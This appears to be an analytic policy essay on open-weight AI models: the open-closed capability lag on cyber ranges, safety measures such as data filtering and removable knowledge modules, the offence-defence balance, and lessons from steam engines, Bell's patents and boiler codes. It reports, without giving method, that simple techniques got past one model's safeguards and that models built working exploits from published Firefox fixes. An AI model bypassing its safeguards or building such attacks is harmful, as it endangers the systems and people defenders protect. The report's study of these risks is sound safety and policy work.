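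They also allow analysts to use other baselines, including hypothetical ones, which offers a reply to the main objection. A government could compare every new model with the tools available on a fixed date, or with a world in which developers had kept all models of that ability closed. Those who prefer the usual comparison with today's tools can point out that blocking the twenty-fourth release would not undo the first twenty-three. That seems right for decisions about a single model, where today's tools are the proper baseline. A fixed baseline is better for judging whether the total risk has become too large and how much to spend on defence. The decision with the most at stake is therefore usually the one about the first open model to reach a new level of ability.

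### How far open models lag

The open-closed lag is how long a capability takes to appear in an open-weight model after it appears in the best closed model. Testers estimate it by giving both kinds of model the same tasks and looking for the earlier closed model whose results the open one matches.

In its July 2026 analysis, AISI tested models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, at four levels from non-expert to expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack through a long series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this range as a closed model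 from nearly seven months earlier.

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It gave the ranges less weight because there were few of them, and noted that they had no active defenders. In its own assessment, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but that the strongest American closed models were significantly better.

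The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together soon afterwards. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

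In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that by December the open model K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new and better-protected ranges. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held. But closed models had made some of their largest advances in the spring, so an open model five months behind in December could do far more than one five months behind in July.

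Estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models tend to be shorter for general ability. Epoch AI found a lag of about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, using an index that combines many tests, it found an average lag of four months since January. On cyber tasks alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

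In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the first public closed model to reach a given score or better and the publication of weights for an open model with that score. The lag has not fallen steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. A lag also keeps growing until a better open model comes out, and by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

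| Estimate | Date | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months (6 for American models) |

These figures measure the lag from the date a closed model became public. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer. But the lag that matters to someone defending a hospital network starts when they could first use a comparable model, and it may be shorter than any figure in the table.

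### Making weights safer before release

If users can undo the training that makes a model decline harmful requests, a developer can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. The developer can also test what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it.

Moonshot tried the first approach with K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), it removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks, but kept general coding skills. The company said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test, while a similar version without these measures solved 90.5 per cent.

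The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and it was the filtered model that matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Filtering probably didn't remove more because a model that is very good at programming can work out much of what it needs for hacking. It may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised, as in virology.

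Because users could remove the safeguards on gpt-oss, OpenAI used worst-case testing, in which it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and measured the result. Özcan and colleagues call the approach sensible but criticise OpenAI for judging the results by its own rules and without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

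Such a test measures the least a model can do, because other people may find better ways to adapt it. For this reason, AISI thinks its figures slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do. The developer of a closed model can respond to new techniques after release, but whoever tests an open model has to anticipate techniques that people may discover years later.

The newest approach is modular training. Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic developed a method called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), which confines each kind of dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026).

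Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to train a model so that its knowledge of particular subjects can be removed. The researchers add extra neurons, the basic computing units of the network, to every layer and divide them into modules, one for each subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on text about virology, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but the researchers freeze the general weights so that only the virology module changes. The virology knowledge collects in that module, and deleting the module removes it. With four subjects, each present or absent, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

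The researchers first tried the method, GRAM, on a small model trained on children's stories, and could make it forget any chosen topic almost as if it had never read about it. They then trained a larger model on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its topic out of the training data from the start, and did not harm general performance. The deleted knowledge was also about as hard to restore with a small amount of further training as knowledge that had been filtered out. When the researchers instead applied an "unlearning" technique to a finished model, the knowledge came back easily because the technique had only suppressed it.

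A third experiment used models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and bypassing it took relatively more resources as the models grew.

A company could publish an open-weight model without its virology module and keep the complete version for approved laboratories. It would have to delete the module from the published files rather than just disable it, because anyone with the files could switch it back on. Dario Amodei's July statement for Anthropic mentioned this research as a promising way to make open weights safer.

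The evidence is still limited. K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiments. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to what someone could do with them. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so mixed with general knowledge that no method can separate them, and Moonshot's results suggest that hacking may be one of these abilities.

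### Whether access helps attackers or defenders

People who want to prevent attacks can download the same weights as people who want to commit them. The offence-defence balance describes which side gains more. In a 2020 paper cited by Kapoor and colleagues, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that the balance for published AI research depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether a remedy exists, and how easily defenders can find and spread it. Publishing software flaws often favours defence, because the software's maker can fix them, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same holds in their own field.

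Biology is the clearest case where releasing weights could favour attackers. If defence takes years longer than attack, as Amodei feared in his July statement for Anthropic, defenders would be at a disadvantage even with the same model. This argument depends on how much laboratory skill an attacker would still need.

Cybersecurity is harder to judge. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Clem Delangue, the company's head, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

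Both could be right about different defenders. A technology company with skilled engineers can run an open-weight model on its own systems the day it comes out. A hospital with old equipment and few technical staff probably can't, and may not be able to install the fixes that others find.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers exploit the flaw before users receive the update. In an October 2026 experiment, Ament, Edelman and Barry (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

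#### The lag as preparation time

If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, their developers can give defenders access to it before open-weight models catch up. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave selected defenders access. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

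Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that it too could build complete attacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this comparison, though UK AISI and CAISI had reported similarly weak safeguards in K3. The defenders' head start had lasted about four months. They found 10,000 flaws in that time, but each flaw stays dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it.

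A simple calculation shows how much a head start is worth. Suppose that defenders begin work when the closed model appears, and that the number of unprotected systems halves every *h* months. If an open-weight model with the same ability follows after a lag of *L* months, the share of systems still exposed is

2^(−L/h).

With a five-month lag, about 18 per cent of systems are still exposed if the number exposed halves every two months, and about 87 per cent if it halves every 24 months.

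| Time for unprotected systems to halve | Exposed after 3 months | After 5 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 18% | 9% |
| 6 months | 71% | 56% | 45% |
| 24 months | 92% | 87% | 82% |

The halving times are invented, but they could roughly describe software that updates itself and equipment that someone has to replace by hand. Delaying an open release from five months to seven halves the exposure of the fast defenders and barely helps the slow ones. Cutting exposure to 10 per cent requires a lag of about 3.3 times the halving time, which is less than seven months for the fast group and more than six and a half years for the slow one. The slow group's figure is far longer than any lag in the estimates above. Where defence is that slow, speeding it up or keeping the dangerous ability out of the weights would help more than a few months' delay.

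The formula probably underestimates how many systems are unprotected in the later months, because some owners never update and the number stops falling. It also assumes defenders know from the first day what to fix. A newly released model may find flaws they missed, and every system with such a flaw is exposed however long the lag was.

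## What open access did for steam power and electronics

If openness spreads the benefits of a basic technology, people should invent more with it once they gain access to what a company had controlled. The dates when access changed are known for both steam engines in Cornwall and the American telephone monopoly's patents, and good records survive of what followed.

### The Cornish pumping engine

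The copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, flooded easily, and the engines that pumped them burned coal that came by sea from Wales. Engineers therefore judged an engine by its "duty", the pounds of water it could raise one foot with each 84-pound bushel of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) reports that the best engines of the type Thomas Newcomen developed in 1712 had a duty of 7 to 10 million. James Watt's reached 18 million and later 26 million. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder no longer had to be heated and cooled at every stroke.

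Watt patented the separate condenser in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. He and his partner Matthew Boulton made their profit by charging each mine a yearly royalty of a third of what it saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work. If the Newcomen engine would have burned £3,000 of coal in a year and Watt's burned £1,200, the mine owed £600. The partners put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801.

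Mine owners welcomed these terms at first but later resented them, partly because Boulton and Watt would not license the patent to local engineers who had their own improvements. Some mines installed unlicensed engines, but in 1799 the courts upheld the patent.

After the patent expired, anyone could build a Watt engine, and Cornish mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt. But the engines hardly improved for about ten years. The mine owners were content to be rid of the royalty, and neglected maintenance and new designs.

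In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report on the design, operation and performance of each engine. They wanted good practice to spread and the engineers to compete. Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine in Cornwall at about the same time and did not patent it, and other engineers copied and refined it. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on the Cornish engine in 1844, reported that changes since 1821 had raised the average duty from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to more than 100 million. An engine with a duty of 50 million needs 44 per cent less coal than one with a duty of 28 million. The improvements were so small and gradual that Pole found it hard to say who had made which.

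The mines had unusually good reasons to share. No theory could predict how well a new engine would work, so engineers learned mostly by comparing existing ones. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the county. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, and a good published result helped an engineer win the next. Bitterness about Watt's patent also encouraged sharing. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents of 1750 to 1852, although Nuvolari considers theirs the liveliest engineering community in the country.

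Nuvolari (2004) calls this kind of sharing among competitors a crucial source of innovation in early industrialisation. The Cornish record supports him, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the reports. The reports first appeared at about the same time as Trevithick's engine, and copper mining was expanding, so mines kept buying new engines. When mining declined after the 1850s, average duty slowly fell, even though the reports continued until 1904. Sharing seems to have improved performance only while mines were buying new engines.

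### How far Watt's patent delayed progress

Nuvolari thinks Watt's patent seriously damaged innovation in steam power. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) cites others who agree. The economic historian Joel Mokyr wrote that Watt had blocked high-pressure engines for many years, and the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argued that he had slowed economic growth. George Selgin and John Turner view the patent more favourably and have questioned how much it blocked.

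Nuvolari's list of Cornish patents gives the critics some support. Cornish engineers took out two steam-engine patents while Watt's was in force and six in the ten years after it expired. Both earlier patents belonged to Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed a new type of engine by 1781, but Boulton and Watt hindered his attempts to perfect it. This suggests that engineers had ideas they could not use. But patents are a poor measure of invention in Cornwall, where many engineers later chose not to take them out.

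Cornwall's engines were neglected for a decade after 1800, so removing the patent did not by itself improve them. This counts against the simplest version of the criticism. The royalties also rewarded a real advance, since Watt had more than doubled the duty of the best earlier engines. Cornwall provided over 40 per cent of his firm's business between 1777 and 1782. The patent probably helped to pay for Watt's engine and then held back improvements that others could have made to it.

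### The transistor licences of 1952

The Bell System, owned by American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), ran most telephone service in the United States. In 1947 its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor, which switches or amplifies an electric current. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, which were bulky and often burned out, and are the basic components of modern computers.

In January 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from its equipment manufacturer, Western Electric. With the case pending, Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices. Some of its engineers also hoped to learn from what other companies did with the transistor. From 1952 Bell offered licences on standard terms, with a $25,000 advance against royalties. That April, more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how transistors worked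 and how to make them. Bell trained Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, and Sony took a licence to build pocket radios.

Nagler and colleagues measured the effect by counting citations. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations are a rough sign that someone has taken an idea further. They matched 72 of Bell's transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1952. After the licensing began, yearly citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 per cent, relative to the average for the matched patents.

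Companies that had attended Bell's courses increased their citations the most relative to the matched average, but about two-thirds of the total increase came from companies that had not attended. When the royalty fell to zero in 1956, citations did not increase further. Permission to use the patents and help in using them apparently mattered more than the price.

The size of the effect is uncertain because no other technology from those years closely resembles the transistor. The earlier *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used a broader set of transistor patents and estimated the effect at 52 per cent. Nagler and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether licensing produced more inventions or only earlier ones.

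### The 1956 decree

The government's case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. Bell avoided being broken up, largely because the Defense Department relied on its research and lobbied on Bell's behalf. In return, Bell had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all US patents in force.

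Watzinger and colleagues compared 4,533 of these patents with 70,180 similar ones belonging to other companies. Citations to both groups fell, as they usually do when patents age, so the effect of the decree is the difference between the two declines. They counted from 1955 because Bell had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954, so companies could expect it.

| Average yearly citations per patent by other companies | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
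|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Comparison patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

The decree raised citations to Bell's patents by 17 per cent. Average annual citations per patent fell by 0.020 less than in the comparison group, and would have been about 0.115 without the decree. Young and small firms and individual inventors cited the patents 32 per cent more. The increase among other companies was about 6 per cent and could have been chance.

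The decree excluded General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse because they already exchanged patents with Bell. These companies did not cite Bell's patents any more after the decree than before. If Bell's fields had simply become more promising, their citations would probably have increased.

Free licensing could also have discouraged Bell from doing research, but Bell kept patenting at nearly the expected rate. This is weak evidence about what an AI company would do. Regulators allowed Bell a return on its investment whether or not it earned royalties, and it could still charge for future patents. A company that earns its income by selling access to its models has more to lose from releasing them openly.

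Citations did not increase in telecommunications, the field the lawsuit was about. The published version of the study (2020) also reports a lasting increase in innovation, but only in other fields. Competitors could now use Bell's telephone patents, but this was worth little because the main buyers of telephone equipment were Bell's operating companies, which bought from Western Electric.

The government sued again in 1974, and in 1984 Bell had to give up its local telephone companies. These companies could now buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) found that patenting in Bell's technologies rose by 19 per cent compared with similar technologies. Bell's own patenting fell by about a quarter, but it produced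 as many important inventions as before. The two periods differ in many ways, but together they suggest that a lack of customers, rather than a lack of access to patents, had held competitors back.

### Computing power, data and customers

Economists call the things a company needs besides an invention in order to profit from it complementary assets. Bell's most important one was its control of the local telephone networks. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply the idea to generative AI. Writing in 2024, they argued that patents and secrecy would not keep rivals out for long, but that established companies would still dominate because they controlled six such assets:

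- computing power for training
- the capacity to run models for many users
- procedures for safety and governance
- the development of benchmarks
- large amounts of data that are not public
- feedback from users, which improves a model and so attracts more users

They expected newcomers to end up building applications on a few large companies' models, much as smartphone developers depend on app stores. They thought the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant (they had Meta in mind) that gave its models away to weaken its rivals or help its other businesses.

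The US agency NTIA made a similar forecast the same year in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of its report on open weights. It expected published weights to do little for competition among the most advanced models and more for competition among the products built on them. As an example of unequal computing power, it noted that Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. NTIA also warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it was if a few companies still controlled most of the chips and skilled people.

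### Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

Part of that forecast now looks too pessimistic. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the frontier in general ability, so the established American companies have not kept everyone else away from it. Most of the strongest open models have come from China rather than Meta.

However, publishing weights has not removed the need for computing power. Someone who downloads K3 can adapt it but can't train its successor without a very large number of chips. The companies that make these models are technology giants or well-funded specialists. There are more of them than Azoulay and colleagues expected, but small firms still enter the market mostly by building applications, as they predicted.

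The open-weight models in the UK AI Security Institute's July cost estimates were cheaper to run than Anthropic's Opus models, one of them far cheaper. The models are not equally capable, so the gap overstates the saving for customers who need the best results, but the saving is real for the many tasks that a weaker model can do.

Competition between hosts should lower prices further, because any company with enough chips can run the same weights. Yet on the day K3's weights came out, most hosts charged the same as Moonshot. One day is too short to judge, but K3's licence requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot, which may give it some influence over their prices. After 1956, Bell's patents carried no such condition for most companies.

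Adoption is harder to establish. Customers rushed to subscribe to K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights, so they may not have cared whether the model was open. In November the House committee chairmen were still asking for a better record of which models are in use.

Open weights help research, though the benefit is hard to measure. For example, other scientists can repeat the GLM-5.3 experiment on Firefox fixes with the same weights. NTIA expected open weights to help universities and non-profit groups in this way, but noted that these groups would still need computing power and often training data.

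None of this evidence includes a comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise, as the study of Bell's patents does. The 17 and 135 per cent increases in that study cannot be used to forecast effects for AI, because they measure citations to patents and depend on what Bell had invented.

### What carries over to model weights

The older cases give good reason to expect that open weights will lead to inventions that the models' developers did not think of, especially from small firms and in fields where the developer does not control the customers. A hospital or machine-tool maker that adapts an open model is roughly in the position of the electronics firms that used Bell's patents. A company trying to sell a general chatbot against rivals with hundreds of millions of users is closer to a telephone maker in 1956, when Bell controlled most of the customers.

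The steam and transistor cases also suggest that releasing weights alone provides only partial openness. Engineers learned from the Cornish reports how each engine was built and how well it ran, and Bell taught its licensees how to make transistors. A model file contains the finished product but not the method used to make it. Technical reports, training code and independent test results are closer to what the Cornish engineers shared, and a developer can publish much of this without publishing the weights. A government that mainly wants faster progress could therefore encourage such disclosure, or pay for shared computing power, even if it has doubts about releasing a particular model.

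Whether developers will keep sharing depends on how they earn money. Cornish investors profited from ore, and Bell from telephone calls. A developer of open models without a comparable source of income, such as hosting fees or sales of chips and cloud services, may stop publishing its best work.

These cases offer little guidance on misuse. Steam boilers could explode, but the explosions killed people nearby, and reading a Cornish report gave a stranger almost no power to hurt anyone at a distance. Transistors had military uses, and Bell held its first briefing, in 1951, for people working on military applications. But a licensee had to build a factory before it had anything to misuse, whereas someone who downloads a model already has the working product.

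Even Bell's patents were not all open from the start. Of the 110 patents by the transistor researchers published by 1952, 27 were delayed by secrecy orders during the Second World War. The government held back particular inventions it thought dangerous to publish, and licensing the rest later still brought large benefits. Officials could keep inventions secret because they could review each application before the patent became public. The equivalent for model weights would be a check before release.

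## Rules on use: steam boilers and electricity

Most advocates of open weights want the law to act when someone puts a model to use, much later than wartime secrecy orders, which stopped an invention before anyone could read about it. *Public Interest Comment* (Chilson and Whitehair, 2024), a reply to NTIA's inquiry written at the Abundance Institute, an American non-profit, defends this view with an analogy to electricity. Governments regulate power stations and transmission lines because of the dangers and economics of supplying current. They do not require power stations to prevent house fires caused by a householder's bad repair. Lawsuits, licences for electricians, product recalls and industry standards deal with those. Chilson and Whitehair conclude that rules on AI models should likewise cover only the direct risks of developing them.

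Supporters of regulating how AI is used, rather than the models themselves, see three advantages. Regulators can learn more about one use than about a model with countless possible uses. Much of the law already exists. For example, a lender who discriminates by race breaks the law whatever software the lender uses. And open and closed models would get equal treatment, because the law would punish whoever did the harm.

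One weakness of the electricity analogy is that a developer can't disconnect a downloaded model the way a power company can disconnect a customer. Steam boilers are a closer match in this respect, since the maker had no control over a boiler after selling it. Boilers also have a longer record of deaths and of laws meant to prevent them.

### Steamboats and the first federal safety laws

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries carried sets of high-pressure boilers made of wrought iron a quarter of an inch thick. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that boiler explosions on American steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because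 they applied only to travel within one state.

In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers burst. From 1831 to 1836 a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. It also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, and that pumping water into very hot steam lowered the pressure. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few river engineers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report that included long extracts from it.

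Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The Act required inspectors to be skilled and to have no financial interest in making boilers. But their only income from the job was a $5 fee from the boat owner for each inspection, and the Act set no criteria for passing a boiler. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

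According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a stronger law. This time the government paid the inspectors, who also licensed engineers and pilots. Each year they tested every boiler on a passenger boat by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. The Act also required a safety valve in a locked case, so the crew could not tamper with it.

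Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers each year, which makes it possible to compare rates. These are averages of their yearly figures:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1830–34 | 33 | 332 |
| 1835–39 | 21 | 252 |
| 1840–44 | 10 | 72 |
| 1845–49 | 9 | 82 |
| 1850–52 | 8 | 119 |
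| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

Boiler explosions were becoming rarer long before the government enforced any rules. After allowing for this trend, and for the age and crowding of the boats, Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 Act had no effect and the 1852 Act had a large one. If the earlier trend had continued, the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 would have been on average about 2.7 times the actual rate.

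The second Act was not the only reason for that. Most boilers burst at or near the dock, where stopping the engine also stopped the pumps it drove, so the water ran low. Around 1850 many boats were fitted with separate pumps that worked while the boat stood still. Glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends came into use at about the same time, and engineers could finally read the Franklin Institute's results. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its rules. Their own statistics point more clearly to the rules, because they found a break after 1852 but none when they tried 1848 or 1850.

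The Act did not end the disasters. In 1865 the overloaded steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than a thousand people. Design World attributes the explosion to low water sloshing against hot metal in already weak boilers as the boat swayed.

### Insurers and the engineers' code

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers in factories and sawmills, where insurers were the first to organise inspection. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* traces the business to Manchester, where boiler users formed an inspection association in 1855. An English company added an insurance policy in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866.

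Insurers had a reason to inspect boilers, since finding a crack could save them from paying for an explosion. By about 1916, when Fitch wrote, they spent roughly half of all premium income on inspection. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects, of which about 22,000 were dangerous. The Hartford company found about 17 dangerous defects per 100 internal inspections between 1866 and 1919, and about 6 in 1920, calculated from the totals in Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction*. Insured boilers had evidently improved, though cautious owners may also have been the most likely to buy insurance.

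The insurance was voluntary, and boiler explosions continued to kill people. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in 1881, reports from the Hartford company's records that 170 boilers exploded in 1880 and killed 259 people. According to Cook, in a typical year in the early 1900s, 300 to 400 boilers exploded violently and boiler accidents killed 400 to 500 people. There were many more boilers by then, so the danger from each one may have fallen.

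In March 1905 an old backup boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, burst and shot up through three floors and the roof. The building collapsed and caught fire with workers trapped inside. *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports 58 dead and 117 injured. Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. Ohio, Michigan and other states then wrote their own rules, which conflicted. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an official who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps on it, one for each standard it had to meet.

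ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a single code. Its members included two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, two professors and an insurance engineer. It could build on the Hartford company's standards, which the boiler makers' trade association had adopted in 1889. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 pages.

ASME could not force anyone to follow its boiler code. California's legislature had authorised an Industrial Accident Commission to write safety orders. The commission consulted manufacturers, boiler users, insurers, city officials and unions, and from 1917 it made the code binding on new boilers by printing the full code in its orders. It set separate safety margins for older boilers and accepted inspections by certified insurance inspectors in place of its own. Western manufacturers had feared that eastern firms would take their market, but Cook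 reports that the largest Californian maker built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, and built them 30 per cent more cheaply. By ASME's count, 49 of the 50 states eventually adopted parts of the code as law.

### How much the code achieved

Boilers and other pressure vessels killed nine people in the United States in 1998 and 21 in 1999, according to official inspectors' figures in *Report Cites Causes of Boiler Accidents* (ACHR News). Even the higher number is about 95 per cent below the toll of the early 1900s.

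Some of the decline would have happened without the code. Electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, as the figures for 1929 showed, so fewer workers stood near a boiler. In the 1930s, makers began to weld boiler drums and X-ray the welds, and reliable flame controls became available. There is also no group of similar states without a code for comparison, although a historian could perhaps compare states that adopted it at different times.

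In 2000, inspectors blamed most boiler and pressure vessel accidents on operators' mistakes or poor maintenance, and attributed only one death to faulty design or manufacture, according to Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase*. That is what one would expect if the construction rules worked, though better steel would have had a similar effect. Federal inspectors began checking locomotives in 1912. *Running Out of Steam* (Aldrich, 2007) found that they sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, but at high cost, and that progress stalled after 1932.

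Claims Journal's *Experts Question Missouri City's Boiler Standards After Blast* (2017) reports that Missouri issues more than 20,000 inspection certificates a year and that inspectors still typically find about 2,000 dangerous boilers and vessels. The article followed an explosion in St. Louis, a city exempt from the state's inspection law. The code and the inspections that enforced it probably contributed a good deal to the long decline, but nobody can say how much.

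### Electrical codes, and what these rules left free

Fire insurers had a financial reason to prevent faulty wiring, just as boiler insurers had one to prevent rust. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected installations for insurers at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, founded the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested wires, switches and later appliances, and let manufacturers put its label on products that passed. In 1897 insurers, engineers, architects and electrical companies agreed on the first National Electrical Code, a set of rules for safe wiring.

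These rules were also private, and they gained force in much the same way as ASME's. Cities and states wrote the code into law and sent inspectors to check new buildings. Even where no law applied, insurers could charge more for a building that didn't meet the code or refuse to cover it.

Chilson and Whitehair count industry standards among the rules on use, but many of these standards applied before a product was used. Manufacturers in California had to build boilers to the code before anyone fired them, and Underwriters Laboratories tested switches before shops sold them. Governments did not restrict the underlying knowledge, so anyone could study steam, read the code and design a better boiler.

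A file of model weights is more like a boiler than a book because it is a working product. The boiler precedent therefore supports testing models before release at least as well as it supports rules on use. The comparison is limited because engineers could calculate how much pressure a steel plate would bear, and nobody has a comparable formula for a safe model.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a model can be safe in this sense. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the Internet, which changed society over decades while people and institutions kept control. They expect the same of AI because organisations will be slow to reorganise around it, as factory owners were with electric motors. They therefore think regulators are right to focus more on how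 people use AI in each sector than on how companies develop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can lack the information needed to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. A criminal planning a phishing attack, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, might request the same persuasive email as an honest marketing department. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the email with stolen data and a false website, and the model has no information about either. A developer who trains the model to refuse will either block useful work or fail to stop the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email filters, browser warnings about false websites and staff training.

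Their wider policy is resilience, which means preparing so that accidents and attacks do less damage. It includes protection for whistleblowers, reports of harmful incidents, early warning systems and help for defenders who want to use AI. They contrast it with "nonproliferation", their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI through export controls, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models. They think such limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Like the signatories of the July letter, they also object to dependence on a few companies' models.

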